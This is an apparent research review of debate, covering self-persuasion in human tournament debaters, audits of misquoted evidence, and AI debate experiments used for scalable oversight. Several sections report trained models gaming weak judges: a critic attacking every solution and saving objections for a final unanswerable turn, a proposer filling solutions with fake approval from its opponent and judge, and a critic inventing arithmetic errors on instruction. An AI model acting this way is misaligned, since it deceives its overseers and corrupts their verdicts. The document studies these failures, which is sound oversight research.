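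Psychologists had studied the effect in laboratories since the 1950s. In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, people did a boring task and then had to convince someone else that it was enjoyable. On an eleven-point scale, those who were paid one dollar rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than people who were paid nothing. Those who were paid 20 dollars rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that 20 dollars was reason enough to say something false, so they had no need to change their minds. If this explanation were complete, tournament debaters would hardly change their minds either, because being assigned a side is reason enough to argue for it.

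Later experiments used mock lawsuits. In 1993, Loewenstein and colleagues had 160 people argue one side of a case. Those arguing for a higher award put a fair settlement about $17,700 higher than their opponents did, and expected the judge to award about $14,500 more. In 1995, Babcock and colleagues found that opposing negotiators disagreed much less if they read the case before learning which side they would take. People therefore seem to read the evidence differently when they already know their side. A 2019 replication found the same pattern, but the effect was about half as large on average.

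### Four debating tournaments

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments between 2019 and 2021, two in person and two online. In each round, debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. They filled in one survey just before the first speech and another after the hour-long debate, but before they heard who had won. Because the draw was public, debaters could not take their side as a hint about which answer was right, whereas people in a laboratory might.

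The surveys measured three things. One motion, for example, regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement.

- For factual beliefs, debaters gave the probability that a statement useful to one side was true. Here the statement was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
- For confidence, they gave the probability that their side of the motion would win at least half of the other debates in that round. Leaving out their own debate kept their opinion of their own skill out of the answer.
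- For attitudes, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, such as a group campaigning for freedom of movement. They had nine possible divisions to choose from.

Debaters on the two sides had the same factual beliefs before they knew the motion. Fifteen minutes of preparation separated them.

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
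|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the proposition | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the proposition | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation to the proposition's cause | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

The gaps in belief and confidence before the debate are far too large to be due to chance, and each is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The early gap in donations could easily be due to chance, though the later one probably isn't. The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the confidence gap was already 6.9 points before the debate, so it grew by less than the table suggests.

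Averaged over the three measures, the effect was 0.18 standard deviations, only 21 percent of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the earlier effects were larger because psychologists chose unusually divisive cases and journals preferred to publish large effects. Still, 15 minutes on one side of a motion separated debaters' factual beliefs more than their politics did. Debaters whose left or right leanings matched the motion were only 4.6 points more likely to believe the facts that supported it.

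An hour of hearing the other side didn't reliably close the gap between debaters assigned to opposite sides. The debaters were listening, since the number of arguments they could list for their opponents' side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The political gap in factual beliefs also shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4, which gives some support to the view that debate makes partisans more reasonable. The gap between the assigned sides may have lasted because debaters spent the hour defending those sides, while the political gap shrank because many were arguing against their own politics. The experiment had a 79 percent chance of detecting a halving of the assigned-side gap in factual beliefs, so it could have missed a more modest narrowing. At the online tournaments, 80 percent of the gap in factual beliefs measured after the debates remained in a final survey on the second day.

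### Money, experience and one-sided preparation

Debaters could win money for accurate answers. If a debater reported a probability *r* (as a fraction) that the answer was yes, and the true answer was *R* (1 for yes, 0 for no), the chance of winning the prize was 1 − (*R* − *r*)². A debater who thinks yes is 60 percent likely has the best chance of winning, 76 percent, by reporting 60 percent. Reporting 70 percent lowers that chance to 75 percent.

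At the online tournaments, the prize was 5 euros for some questions and 50 for others. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but that drop could be due to chance. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that self-persuasion persists even when incentives increase tenfold.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the scoring rule barely penalises small errors. Misreporting an accurate belief reduces the chance of winning the 50-euro prize by the square of the error. If each side moved by 4 percentage points, the average debater's chance fell by 0.16 percentage points, a loss of about 8 cents. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate the loss at 2 euros by comparing the debaters with the tournaments' adjudicators, who answered the same questions, but the adjudicators may have known more about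 the topics.

Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the others, but their confidence in their side was just as biased. The smaller factual gap is consistent with practice teaching detachment, although people who detach easily may also be more likely to keep debating. The online adjudicators, mostly experienced debaters, predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs when the actual gap was 7.8, so debaters evidently develop this bias even though they know that other debaters do.

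One-sided preparation is part of the cause. On average, debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they didn't allow for having searched harder for arguments on their own side. This accounts for an estimated 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the shift in confidence.

Assigning people a side can therefore create a little of the conviction that critics say assigned debaters lack. Someone who began 50 percent confident in their side would end up at about 54 percent. This shift is worthless as evidence, because its direction depends on which side they were assigned. If a judge asked both sides for their honest opinions after a debate, the two biases would roughly cancel, but asking only one side would give a biased answer.

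Each round of the tournaments had a new motion, so they don't settle what happens when a student argues both sides of the same question, the practice Muir and Mitchell defended. If students keep switching sides on one topic, later shifts in belief might undo earlier ones, or students might end up believing whatever they argued last.

Conviction may also help debaters win. Those whose beliefs already matched their assigned side got slightly higher marks from the adjudicators, but the evidence is marginal (*p* just under 0.10). It may also have the same flaw as the AI experiment by Carro and colleagues, since the side more people already believe may be easier to argue.

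### Does debating make students more rigorous?

A 1999 meta-analysis pooled studies of training in public communication. The correlation between training and critical thinking was 0.18 in studies that followed students over time and 0.20 in studies that compared groups at a single point in time. Competitive speech and debate had the largest effect of the kinds of training studied.

The abstract describes this as a 44 percent increase in critical thinking ability. The figure comes from a way of displaying correlations that hypothetically splits everyone into a better half and a worse half. A correlation of 0.18 puts 59 percent of trained students in the better half, against 41 percent of untrained ones, and 59 is 44 percent more than 41. It doesn't measure how much anyone's thinking improved. A one-off comparison also can't show whether debate improved students' thinking or the team attracted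 students who were already better thinkers.

Following students over time doesn't remove the problem without a comparison group. Walker and Kettler (2020), in *Developing Critical Thinking Skills in High Ability Adolescents*, found that scores on a critical-thinking test rose by 0.40 standard deviations after a course in debate and argument analysis. But every student in the study took the course, so scores could have risen partly because the students were older or had seen the test before.

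The best evidence comes from Boston, where Schueler and Larned (2023), in *Interscholastic policy debate promotes critical thinking*, used ten years of school records covering 3,515 students who had debated at some point. Debaters had started out with better reading scores and attendance than classmates who never joined, so comparing the two groups would have overstated debate's benefits. Schueler and Larned therefore compared each student's scores in years with and without debate. Reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in the debating years, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

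This removes every difference between students that stays the same from year to year, but not changes that coincide with debate, such as a student getting serious about school at fifteen and joining the team for that reason. Two results in Education Next's *Resolved*, their own summary of the work, make this less likely. Maths scores hardly changed, though a student who had become more serious about school in general should have improved there too. The gain was also larger on questions about comprehension and analysis (0.10) than on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation (0.06). A new interest in politics could still explain both the better reading and the decision to debate.

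The results for graduation are less convincing. Eighty percent of debaters finished high school within five years, compared with 68 percent of similar students at schools with no debate team. The debaters had all volunteered for evening and weekend tournaments, while the comparison group included many students who would never have done so. Schueler and Larned acknowledge that selection could explain some or all of the difference in graduation rates.

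Random assignment would deal with selection. Fiala (2017), in *Academic Debate*, registered a trial that used a coin flip to choose which Czech high-school classes would have compulsory debate workshops. The outcomes included a standardised exam, a test of students' ability to spot fake news, and willingness to cooperate with people who hold different opinions. Data collection finished in January 2019 with 650 students in 30 classes, but the registry entry listed no results when Fiala last updated it in March 2024. The trial was designed to detect effects of about 0.47 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed an effect the size of Boston's.

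Whether arguing both sides makes students open-minded is even less certain. Ethics Unwrapped says it does but cites no study of debaters. Critics have worried that students instead come to think every position is as good as any other. *Evaluating the Impact of Debate on Student Personal Epistemologies* (2025), a conference paper, reports an experiment with 180 secondary students that found no significant difference in this kind of relativism between students who debated and those who didn't. But an experiment with two groups of 90 would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

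A debate league gives students research, coaching, deadlines and an audience along with an assigned side, and the Boston gains could come from any of these. To find out what assignment contributes, researchers would have to compare students who switch sides with students who debate just as much but always argue the side they prefer.

### Checking the quotations

Reading tests measure whether a student can understand a source, but a student who understands it may still misreport it to win a debate. In the 1960s, debate coaches began to check for this by recording debates and looking up the quotations.

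The best-known audit, by Robert Newman and Keith Sanders, covered a college final at West Point. Of 71 pieces of evidence, three were fabricated and 23 were misrepresented, together more than a third (Claggett, 1966, *A Study in the Ethical Use of Evidence in High School Debating*). In an earlier study of four college debates, Carl Larson and Kim Giffin found eight manufactured or misrepresented pieces and could not trace another 42 because the debaters had given too little information about their sources.

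Claggett then repeated this with a Michigan high-school final, using a hidden tape recorder that only the event's manager knew about. The debaters used 44 pieces of evidence, of which Claggett classed 19 as accurate, 12 as harmlessly inaccurate and 13 as misrepresentations. These add up to 44, but Claggett also failed to find three of the quotations, so the categories must overlap. In one case, *Time* had written that inflation in most countries had the same causes as in the United States, and listed three. A debater presented this as a statement about the current inflationary threat in the United States, and a teammate later said that *Time* had given those as the only causes.

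Other cases were milder. Claggett counted two misrepresentations because a debater had misheard the other team, and two more because the negative team read a shortened quotation from a commercial handbook, once in each of two speeches. In the original, the labour secretary Willard Wirtz said that people feared inflation "despite the fact" that prices had been stable for four years. The debater quoted only the part about stable prices and left out the fear of inflation. Wirtz did say that prices were stable, so this was much less serious than inventing a source.

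*Verifiability and Veracity of Evidence* (Rist, 1981) covered more debates and found a lower rate. Rist recorded a South Dakota championship, telling coaches and judges that the study was about the order of arguments, and analysed eight of the debates. Only 92 of the 336 citations gave enough detail to check. Debaters had changed the wording in 24 of these, and Rist thought the changes might have affected the meaning in five. In three other cases the source didn't exist, and in two more a real source didn't contain the quotation. One passage that a debater attributed to *U.S. News & World Report* came from a Mobil Oil advertisement in the magazine.

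Rist may have been too lenient. One debater said that an accident at any operating reactor would kill 30,000 to 40,000 people early on. The source gave that figure for one kind of radioactive release at one plant, yet Rist judged the paraphrase accurate. The 244 citations that nobody could check were probably no more reliable than the 92 checkable ones.

*Debate community perceptions of the ethicality of evidence use* (Keeshan, 1979) describes a 1964 survey in which students considered it clearly unethical to invent evidence or take it out of context. They thought that failing to identify a source was ethical but poor tactics. Tolerating unidentified sources made the rule against inventing or distorting evidence hard to enforce, because nobody can show that a quotation is false without knowing its supposed source. The American Forensic Association had a procedure for punishing offenders,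 but by 1979 nobody had used it.

The rewards help explain the results. Suppose a distorted quotation raises a team's chance of winning from 50 percent to 60 if nobody notices, but loses the round if somebody does. Distorting then improves the team's odds if the chance of exposure is below one in six. Opponents in 1966 or 1980 had no library to check quotations in during a round, so for most quotations the chance of exposure was probably lower than that.

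These audits are poor evidence against assigned sides in particular, because none of them compared debaters with people arguing for what they believed, and a sincere campaigner may quote just as selectively. The sample is also tiny, and neither Claggett nor Rist could tell carelessness from intent. Self-persuasion makes this harder still, since a debater who has come to believe a side may honestly misread a source in its favour. The audits do show that an opponent with every reason to expose a false quotation won't reliably do so if checking it is impractical.

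### One model arguing both sides

Checking quotations is easier in AI debate, at least when the designers have the source text, because a program can compare each quotation with the source before the judge sees it. This would catch the invented quotations that Bob produced for a weakened judge, but not an accurate quotation that misleads by omission, like the one from Wirtz.

One way self-persuasion might affect a model is through the conversation itself. A model that has just written a case for X still has that case in its context when it answers the next question, much like a debater who has spent 15 minutes thinking of arguments for one side. Developers can remove this influence by asking the question again in a new conversation, which is impossible with a person. Babcock's result suggests also having the model take notes on a passage before it learns which side it will argue.

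Arguing an assigned side could also affect a model through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In self-play, both roles usually share the same weights, so a habit that training reinforces in one role may appear in the other, or when an ordinary user asks a question. If the designers assign X and Y equally often, training rewards the model for arguing each side well when told to, but doesn't directly reward a preference for either. However, if the judge is easier to persuade of X, the model may discover more winning arguments for X, and those arguments could influence what it says when nobody has assigned it a side. In the human studies, people's beliefs shifted partly because they had thought of more arguments for one side. This makes a similar effect in models plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

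No published test appears to have measured whether debate training changes a model's answers outside debate. Such a test could be based on the tournaments. Researchers could take a set of two-answer questions, pick one answer to each at random, and train a model to argue only for those answers. They would ask the model every question in a fresh conversation before and after training, since models already favour some answers before they are trained to debate. If the model's answers moved towards the sides it was assigned, it would have persuaded itself. Training a second copy to argue both sides of every question would show whether switching sides prevents this.

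## What AI debaters learn when they are trained

Published training experiments have instead measured what happens inside the debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first to make judges clearly more accurate. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model argued about a short story that they could read and the judge could not. One copy was assigned to defend the correct answer to a comprehension question, and the other was assigned the most tempting wrong answer. Each copy's reward depended on how confident the judge was in that copy's answer at the end.

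The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent made no clear difference to accuracy. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, taking 98 percent of the quotations in their second speech from their first.

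Neither debater could concede its assigned answer, so persistence was guaranteed. The gain in the judge's accuracy is some evidence of sensitivity to truth, because both sides received the same training and it must have helped true answers more than false ones. But that could have happened because each debater quoted more of the story. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77 percent of the time after a debate and 75 percent after reading speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Verdicts were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and so could not reply.

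The replies may not have been very good. In the sample transcript, both debaters open their replies with almost the same sentence, each accusing the other of "a misinterpretation" of a character's words. This is only one transcript, but that accusation would fit nearly any question about any story.

### A critic that condemned everything

A 2026 experiment on competition mathematics let the model choose its own answers. When two debaters each proposed a solution, they often proposed essentially the same one, then agreed or argued about superficial details. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes abandoning a similar format early on, because debaters judged only on their final answers had no incentive to engage with each other. The mathematics experiment therefore used a proposer and a critic, both played by the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the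 main judge.

In the shorter format, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic commented on it. The longer format added a reply from the proposer and a final comment from the critic. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training in both formats. With the weaker judge, accuracy was higher than in training without a critic but lower than in training on the true answers.

Meanwhile, the judge became less reliable. In the longer format, its share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, often insisting that it was not a complete proof. In the longer format, it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

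This critic failed two of the three tests of genuine opposition. It was persistent, but it made the judge harsher on correct solutions and repeated much the same complaint whatever the solution contained.

The proposer could still improve because training compared its attempts with one another. Each step ran eight debates per question and reinforced the solutions that earned more than the average of the eight. Suppose four of the eight solutions are right, and after the critic has argued against them, the judge accepts right solutions 10 percent of the time and wrong ones 2 percent. The average acceptance rate is 6 percent, so right solutions do 4 points better than average and wrong ones 4 points worse. Training still favours right answers, even though the judge rejects 94 percent of solutions. This advantage would disappear if the critic became equally good at defeating right and wrong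 solutions.

The experimenters gave two explanations for the critic's behaviour. It was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, so it had no reason to be honest about correct ones, and it always spoke last. They suggested penalising the critic whenever the proposer could show that an objection was spurious, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. Simultaneous closing statements would prevent the critic from raising last-minute objections that the proposer can't answer, but it would still have an incentive to attack every solution. A related training method, which has improved results in code and factual writing, gives its critic and generator feedback from an external validator, so it can be used only where something other than the judge can check the work.

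The plotted results come from a single run of each format, and the experimenters spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the prompts for training without a critic. They also tried using the Qwen model as the judge, which could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start, so the formats led to similar accuracy. The critic still learned the same kind of attack, but more slowly.

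### Training with a frozen judge at Google DeepMind

The most detailed test so far is a set of experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which one model played both Alice and Bob for rewards of *r* and 1 − *r*. The model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67 percent of the problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Training used only the judge's votes, so the true answers were available for measuring what had gone wrong.

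Much went wrong without Bob. In one math problem, a boss brings a secretary nine letters during the day, numbered in order of arrival, and puts each on top of the pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type whatever letters remain?

Alice answered 128, the number of possible sets of leftovers from the first seven letters, with letter 9 always typed before them. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive after some of the leftovers are finished. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities, and adding these up over every set gives 704. A critic could have pointed this out in one sentence. Alice filled the solution with imaginary remarks in which Bob could find no flaws and a judge found everything clear, and it called the problem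 an "easy win". The real judge repeated Alice's reasoning and accepted the answer.

By 30 percent of the way through training, Alice was impersonating Bob or the judge in about 90 percent of its solutions, and by 60 percent of the way through, it did so in nearly all of them. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob present, Alice stopped doing this, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Its peak accuracy on new problems was also higher.

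| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the true answers. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more in practice. Without Bob, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and Alice's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy both held up for much longer. A developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

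Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak is higher, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also pools three runs without Bob and four with him, including runs with different word limits and one with a different prompt. There was only one run on the true answers.

The debate runs also learned more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, to a quarter of the rate used without Bob, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training would delay judge exploitation even if Bob's critiques were useless, so it may account for some of debate's stability. It is less clear that it explains the higher peak. Training Alice alone at the lower rate, for long enough to make up for the slower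 learning, would show how much Bob contributed.

### What Bob learned

Late in training, Bob rarely conceded under either its honest or its adversarial prompts, even when Alice was right, so it easily passes the test of persistence. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree but did not study what such critics would learn in training.

The evidence on sensitivity to truth is mixed. The judge's reliability stayed roughly stable when Bob took part, but it should have fallen if Bob's attacks had damaged right and wrong solutions equally. This evidence is only indirect, because the judges with and without Bob read different solutions and had different instructions. In the debates, the judge's prompt warned that Bob had to look for flaws even in correct solutions, so the judge could ignore the fact that Bob objected and consider only the objection's content.

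A more direct test would take right and wrong solutions from late in training, have the judge vote on each with and without Bob's critique, and compare the votes.

The published transcripts include both useful and useless critiques. Bob's objection to the cubic equation described earlier was correct and changed the outcome. Another problem asks for every *x* that makes log₂ *x*, 1 + log₄ *x* and log₈ 4*x* consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. Alice correctly answered 64 and 1/4. Bob called this wrong, claiming that Alice had contradicted itself about what happens when the first term is zero. The first term is zero only when *x* = 1, which makes the terms 0, 1 and 2/3. These can't form a geometric sequence because no ratio turns 0 into 1. The judge worked through the objection and rejected it.

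Bob also overlooked the most debatable part of the solution. When *x* = 1/4, the terms are −2, 0 and 0, which form a geometric sequence only if the ratio is allowed to be zero. Bob could have raised this ambiguity, but instead made a baseless accusation that sounded more serious.

Late in training, Bob mostly pointed out skipped steps and quibbled over the question. Complaints about wording sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority. This is a narrow range of objections, although to point out a skipped step Bob at least has to refer to the specific solution. Kenton and colleagues did not measure how varied the objections were, so the test of variety remains unresolved.

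Bob probably attacks correct solutions more because of the reward used in debate than because it can't recognise them. Kenton and colleagues trained it separately on fixed solutions whose correctness they knew, rewarding it for classifying them correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well.

They also tried rewarding Bob when the judge reached the true verdict, which meant Bob had to defend right solutions and refute wrong ones. Bob improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge rarely changed its mind. Rewarding critics for the truth may therefore not be enough to make them effective, even when developers know the truth and can use it in training.

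The task may have made persuasion harder. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer. So even after Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might still have had to solve the problem. That removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which depends on a single exposed flaw being enough to decide the debate.

Training corrected deception in Alice but not in Bob. When prompted to give convincing wrong answers, Alice obeyed at first, and once wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the prompt and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as usual. When Bob was instructed to deceive the weakened judge, it kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, but Alice's accuracy still rose.

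The difference makes sense given their rewards. A right answer usually helps Alice win, whereas a true criticism helps Bob only if the judge can tell it from a false one. Both were mild tests of deception, because the models were following a prompt that the reward could override. Kenton and colleagues left the study of models that have learned to deceive to later work.

### What kept Bob from winning every debate

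In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and won almost every debate. The judge was biased towards longer arguments, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed during training. They then limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the number of extra words. Bob's private reasoning still had no length limit. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

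A word limit prevents Bob from winning through length, but it doesn't make a true objection more likely to win than a false one. It can even favor false objections, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, while a false accusation needs only a few. Kenton and colleagues think that training current models to debate will lead them to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

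The limit might also explain why Bob did less damage than the critic in the Qwen experiment, whose speeches could run to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words. Kenton and colleagues instead emphasise that the Qwen model could solve most of its problems before training, which they think led the experimenters to cut its reasoning short artificially. The judges were different too, so we can't tell from the two experiments which difference mattered.

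Kenton and colleagues also tried a critic that did not learn during training, and debates that allowed draws. In both cases, Alice did no better than with no critic at all, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. That fits the result for the fixed critic, which would keep missing the same kinds of errors while Alice learned to exploit this. It fits the result for draws less well, because a critic that can draw may stop looking for errors even if it is still learning. All of these runs were preliminary, and the paper reports them only briefly.

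Irving and colleagues warned that debaters that train together could also cycle through strategies without improving overall, but matches between earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob showed no clear sign of this. Alice kept improving until about 40 percent of the way through training, and Bob until about 25 percent. But each version only faced opponents from at most 5 percent of training earlier or later, so the comparison would have missed it if an Alice from the end of training had forgotten how to beat a Bob from near the start.

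Letting Alice reply to Bob made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped the weakened judge, which could not reason step by step. With a reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as under the standard judge, and the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics. In one of these debates, Bob told the judge to examine Alice's derivative carefully but named no error. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge agreed.

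The longer Qwen format also included a reply from the proposer, but the critic spoke last and used its final speech to make a surprise attack that the proposer could not answer. Here Alice spoke last, which may be why the extra turn was more useful. However, Alice also learned to use that turn to bluster, with the same capitals and accusations as Bob's critiques.

### Does a critic need to be optimised?

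Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to separate the benefit of having a critic from the benefit of making the critic better at winning. In its 2026 experiments, the group generated many solutions and critiques and selected the ones that did best with the judge, rather than training any models.

1. A model writes 50 solutions to a question.
2. The model writes 50 critiques of each solution.
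3. A weaker judge reads each solution with each critique and estimates the probability that the solution is right.
4. For each solution, the critic draws *m* critiques at random and uses the one that leaves the solution with the lowest score.
5. The proposer draws *n* solutions and submits the one with the highest expected score after the critic has replied.

This procedure is called nested best-of-*N* because the critic's selection happens inside the proposer's. Raising *n* increases the selection pressure on the proposer to win, and raising *m* does the same for the critic. When *m* = 1, the critic samples one critique and uses it.

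The researchers can calculate the effect of these choices without actually making the draws. Rank *N* solutions from worst to best by score. If draws can repeat, the chance of choosing the solution ranked *i* is

(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the *n* draws ranks above *i*. Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which all *n* rank below *i*. With 50 solutions, the best one has a 2 percent chance of being chosen when *n* = 1 and an 18 percent chance when *n* = 10.

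The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write solutions and critiques for 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be right. Adding a critic prevented this, and it also helped on the formal proofs, where the judge had the same kind of weakness. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

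Optimising the critic by letting it choose the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy in any of the three areas.

| Judge's score | No critique | Typical critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Without a critic, the proposer prefers the wrong solution. A typical critique puts the right one ahead. The strongest critique widens the gap but leads to the same choice, because selection depends only on how the solutions rank.

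Optimising a critic would also make no difference if it became equally more damaging to right and wrong solutions, because all the scores would fall together and the ranking would stay the same. The result therefore fits either a critic that was already good enough or one that merely became more persuasive. Comparing how far the scores fell for right and wrong solutions would help distinguish these explanations. The unoptimised critic does show some sensitivity to truth on the programming problems and proofs, since it could only have raised accuracy there by moving right solutions up the ranking.

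Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have shown that optimising critics is useless, since its tests could have missed a small benefit. A weakly optimised critic can't change the ranking much, and strong optimisation relies on a few extreme critiques, which makes the estimates noisier. Optimising the critic did have a clear effect on some individual questions. A further test on 30 randomly chosen questions gave broadly the same results as the main one.

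The researchers also turned off the model's private reasoning to save money, so the critic often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust the critic. A critic that could reason before responding might gain more from optimisation.

Longer arguments don't explain the whole benefit of debate. When the researchers gave the proposer as much room to reason as the longest debates used, debate was still more accurate on the programming problems and puzzles. On the formal proofs, the extra reasoning helped more than debate did, and letting the proposer reply to the critic reduced accuracy.

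These results seem to conflict with the failure of the fixed critic at Google DeepMind. One possible reason is that selecting the best of ten solutions uses only what the model already tends to write. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so Alice can develop a trick over many steps and use it on every problem. Arcadia Alignment says that its method can't detect tricks that spread between questions. A fixed critic may therefore be enough against a proposer that chooses among ten answers, but not against one trained to beat it.

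### Prover–estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report a more pessimistic result from a different kind of debate. They tested a method that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find. For example, a dishonest debater might split a claim into many smaller ones, knowing that some combination of them must be false but not which. The honest debater can't find the error either, much like Bob in the prime-counting game when the numbers are very large.

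In prover–estimator debate, a prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The estimator doesn't have to find the error in a flawed argument. The prover then picks the smaller claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the two repeat the process until they reach something simple enough to check. The prover is rewarded for exposing bad estimates and the estimator for avoiding them.

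Suppose a claim depends on ten smaller claims, and the estimator predicts that one is probably false but can't identify which. It can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the ten are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 35 percent, so the estimator can give the whole claim a low probability without locating the error. If a dishonest prover can't locate the error either, it can't reliably choose a claim on which the estimator is wrong.

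The theory's guarantees apply only to stable arguments, in which small changes in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. The argument in this example is not stable. If the estimator gave each smaller claim 95 percent instead, the chance that all ten are true would rise to about 60 percent, so a small mistake in each estimate would change the verdict on the whole claim.

Guan and Hou trained provers and estimators on reading-comprehension questions, mostly with a one-billion-weight Llama model. A stronger model checked the simple claims at the end. They trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always gave 50 percent would score 0.25.

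Neither model learned much. The estimator's scores fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion weights did no better, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50 percent.

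Guan and Hou's conclusion that the models converged on degenerate strategies, and that the failure was structural rather than a matter of scale, is stronger than their measurements support. They tracked how far the prover moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probability to every output. It stayed almost flat, and they write that the trained prover behaved much like one that had never changed. With the smallest model, they updated the prover only once every five rounds in a run of up to 100 rounds, so it had at most about 20 updates.

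The prover barely changed during training, so it did not collapse into a degenerate strategy. A collapse should have narrowed its outputs and moved it away from the original model, and it would probably have increased its reward. The weak arguments in the sample debate are more likely to be what such a small model would have written without training. Guan and Hou list model size, shallow debates and unreliable feedback among the experiment's limitations.

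The experiment shows that a well-designed reward is not enough if the models can't find the behaviour it is meant to encourage. Guan and Hou suggest that future work check the feedback first, then train the estimator by itself until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let the two models learn from each other. They would look for obfuscated arguments once this works, because a prover that can't yet split up a claim sensibly can't hide an error in the pieces.

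## Whether self-play keeps opponents varied

A debater's arguments can become less varied as it learns to win, because training reinforces whatever already works. Suppose a critic checks arithmetic in half of its critiques and assumptions in the other half, and wins 60 percent of the time with arithmetic and 50 percent with assumptions. If each round of training adjusts the share of each habit in proportion to its win rate, the odds in favour of arithmetic grow by a factor of 1.2 a round. After 20 rounds, the critic checks arithmetic about 97 percent of the time and rarely checks assumptions, even though doing so would still win half its debates and catch errors that checking arithmetic can't.

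This calculation assumes that the opponent never changes. In self-play, the proposer learns too, and it may become more careful with its arithmetic. The critic then wins less often by checking arithmetic, and checking assumptions becomes the better strategy. An opponent that adapts might therefore keep the critic's strategies varied, or it might only make the critic cycle through the same few.

### How a single opponent leads to cycling

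Some games have the structure of rock-paper-scissors, in which every strategy loses to another. Imagine a debate with three styles. A sweeping case makes many points, a targeted attack takes apart the weakest point it can find, and a cautious case makes so few claims that there is little to attack. The sweeping case beats the cautious one because it gives the judge more reasons. The chances of winning might be:

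| | Against sweeping | Against targeted | Against cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping case | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Targeted attack | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Cautious case | 30% | 70% | 50% |

If a debater starts with sweeping cases and trains only against its latest version, it will learn targeted attacks, then cautious cases, then sweeping cases again. The third version loses to the first, and the fourth is the same as the first. This cycle looks like steady progress because each version beats the one before it 70 percent of the time.

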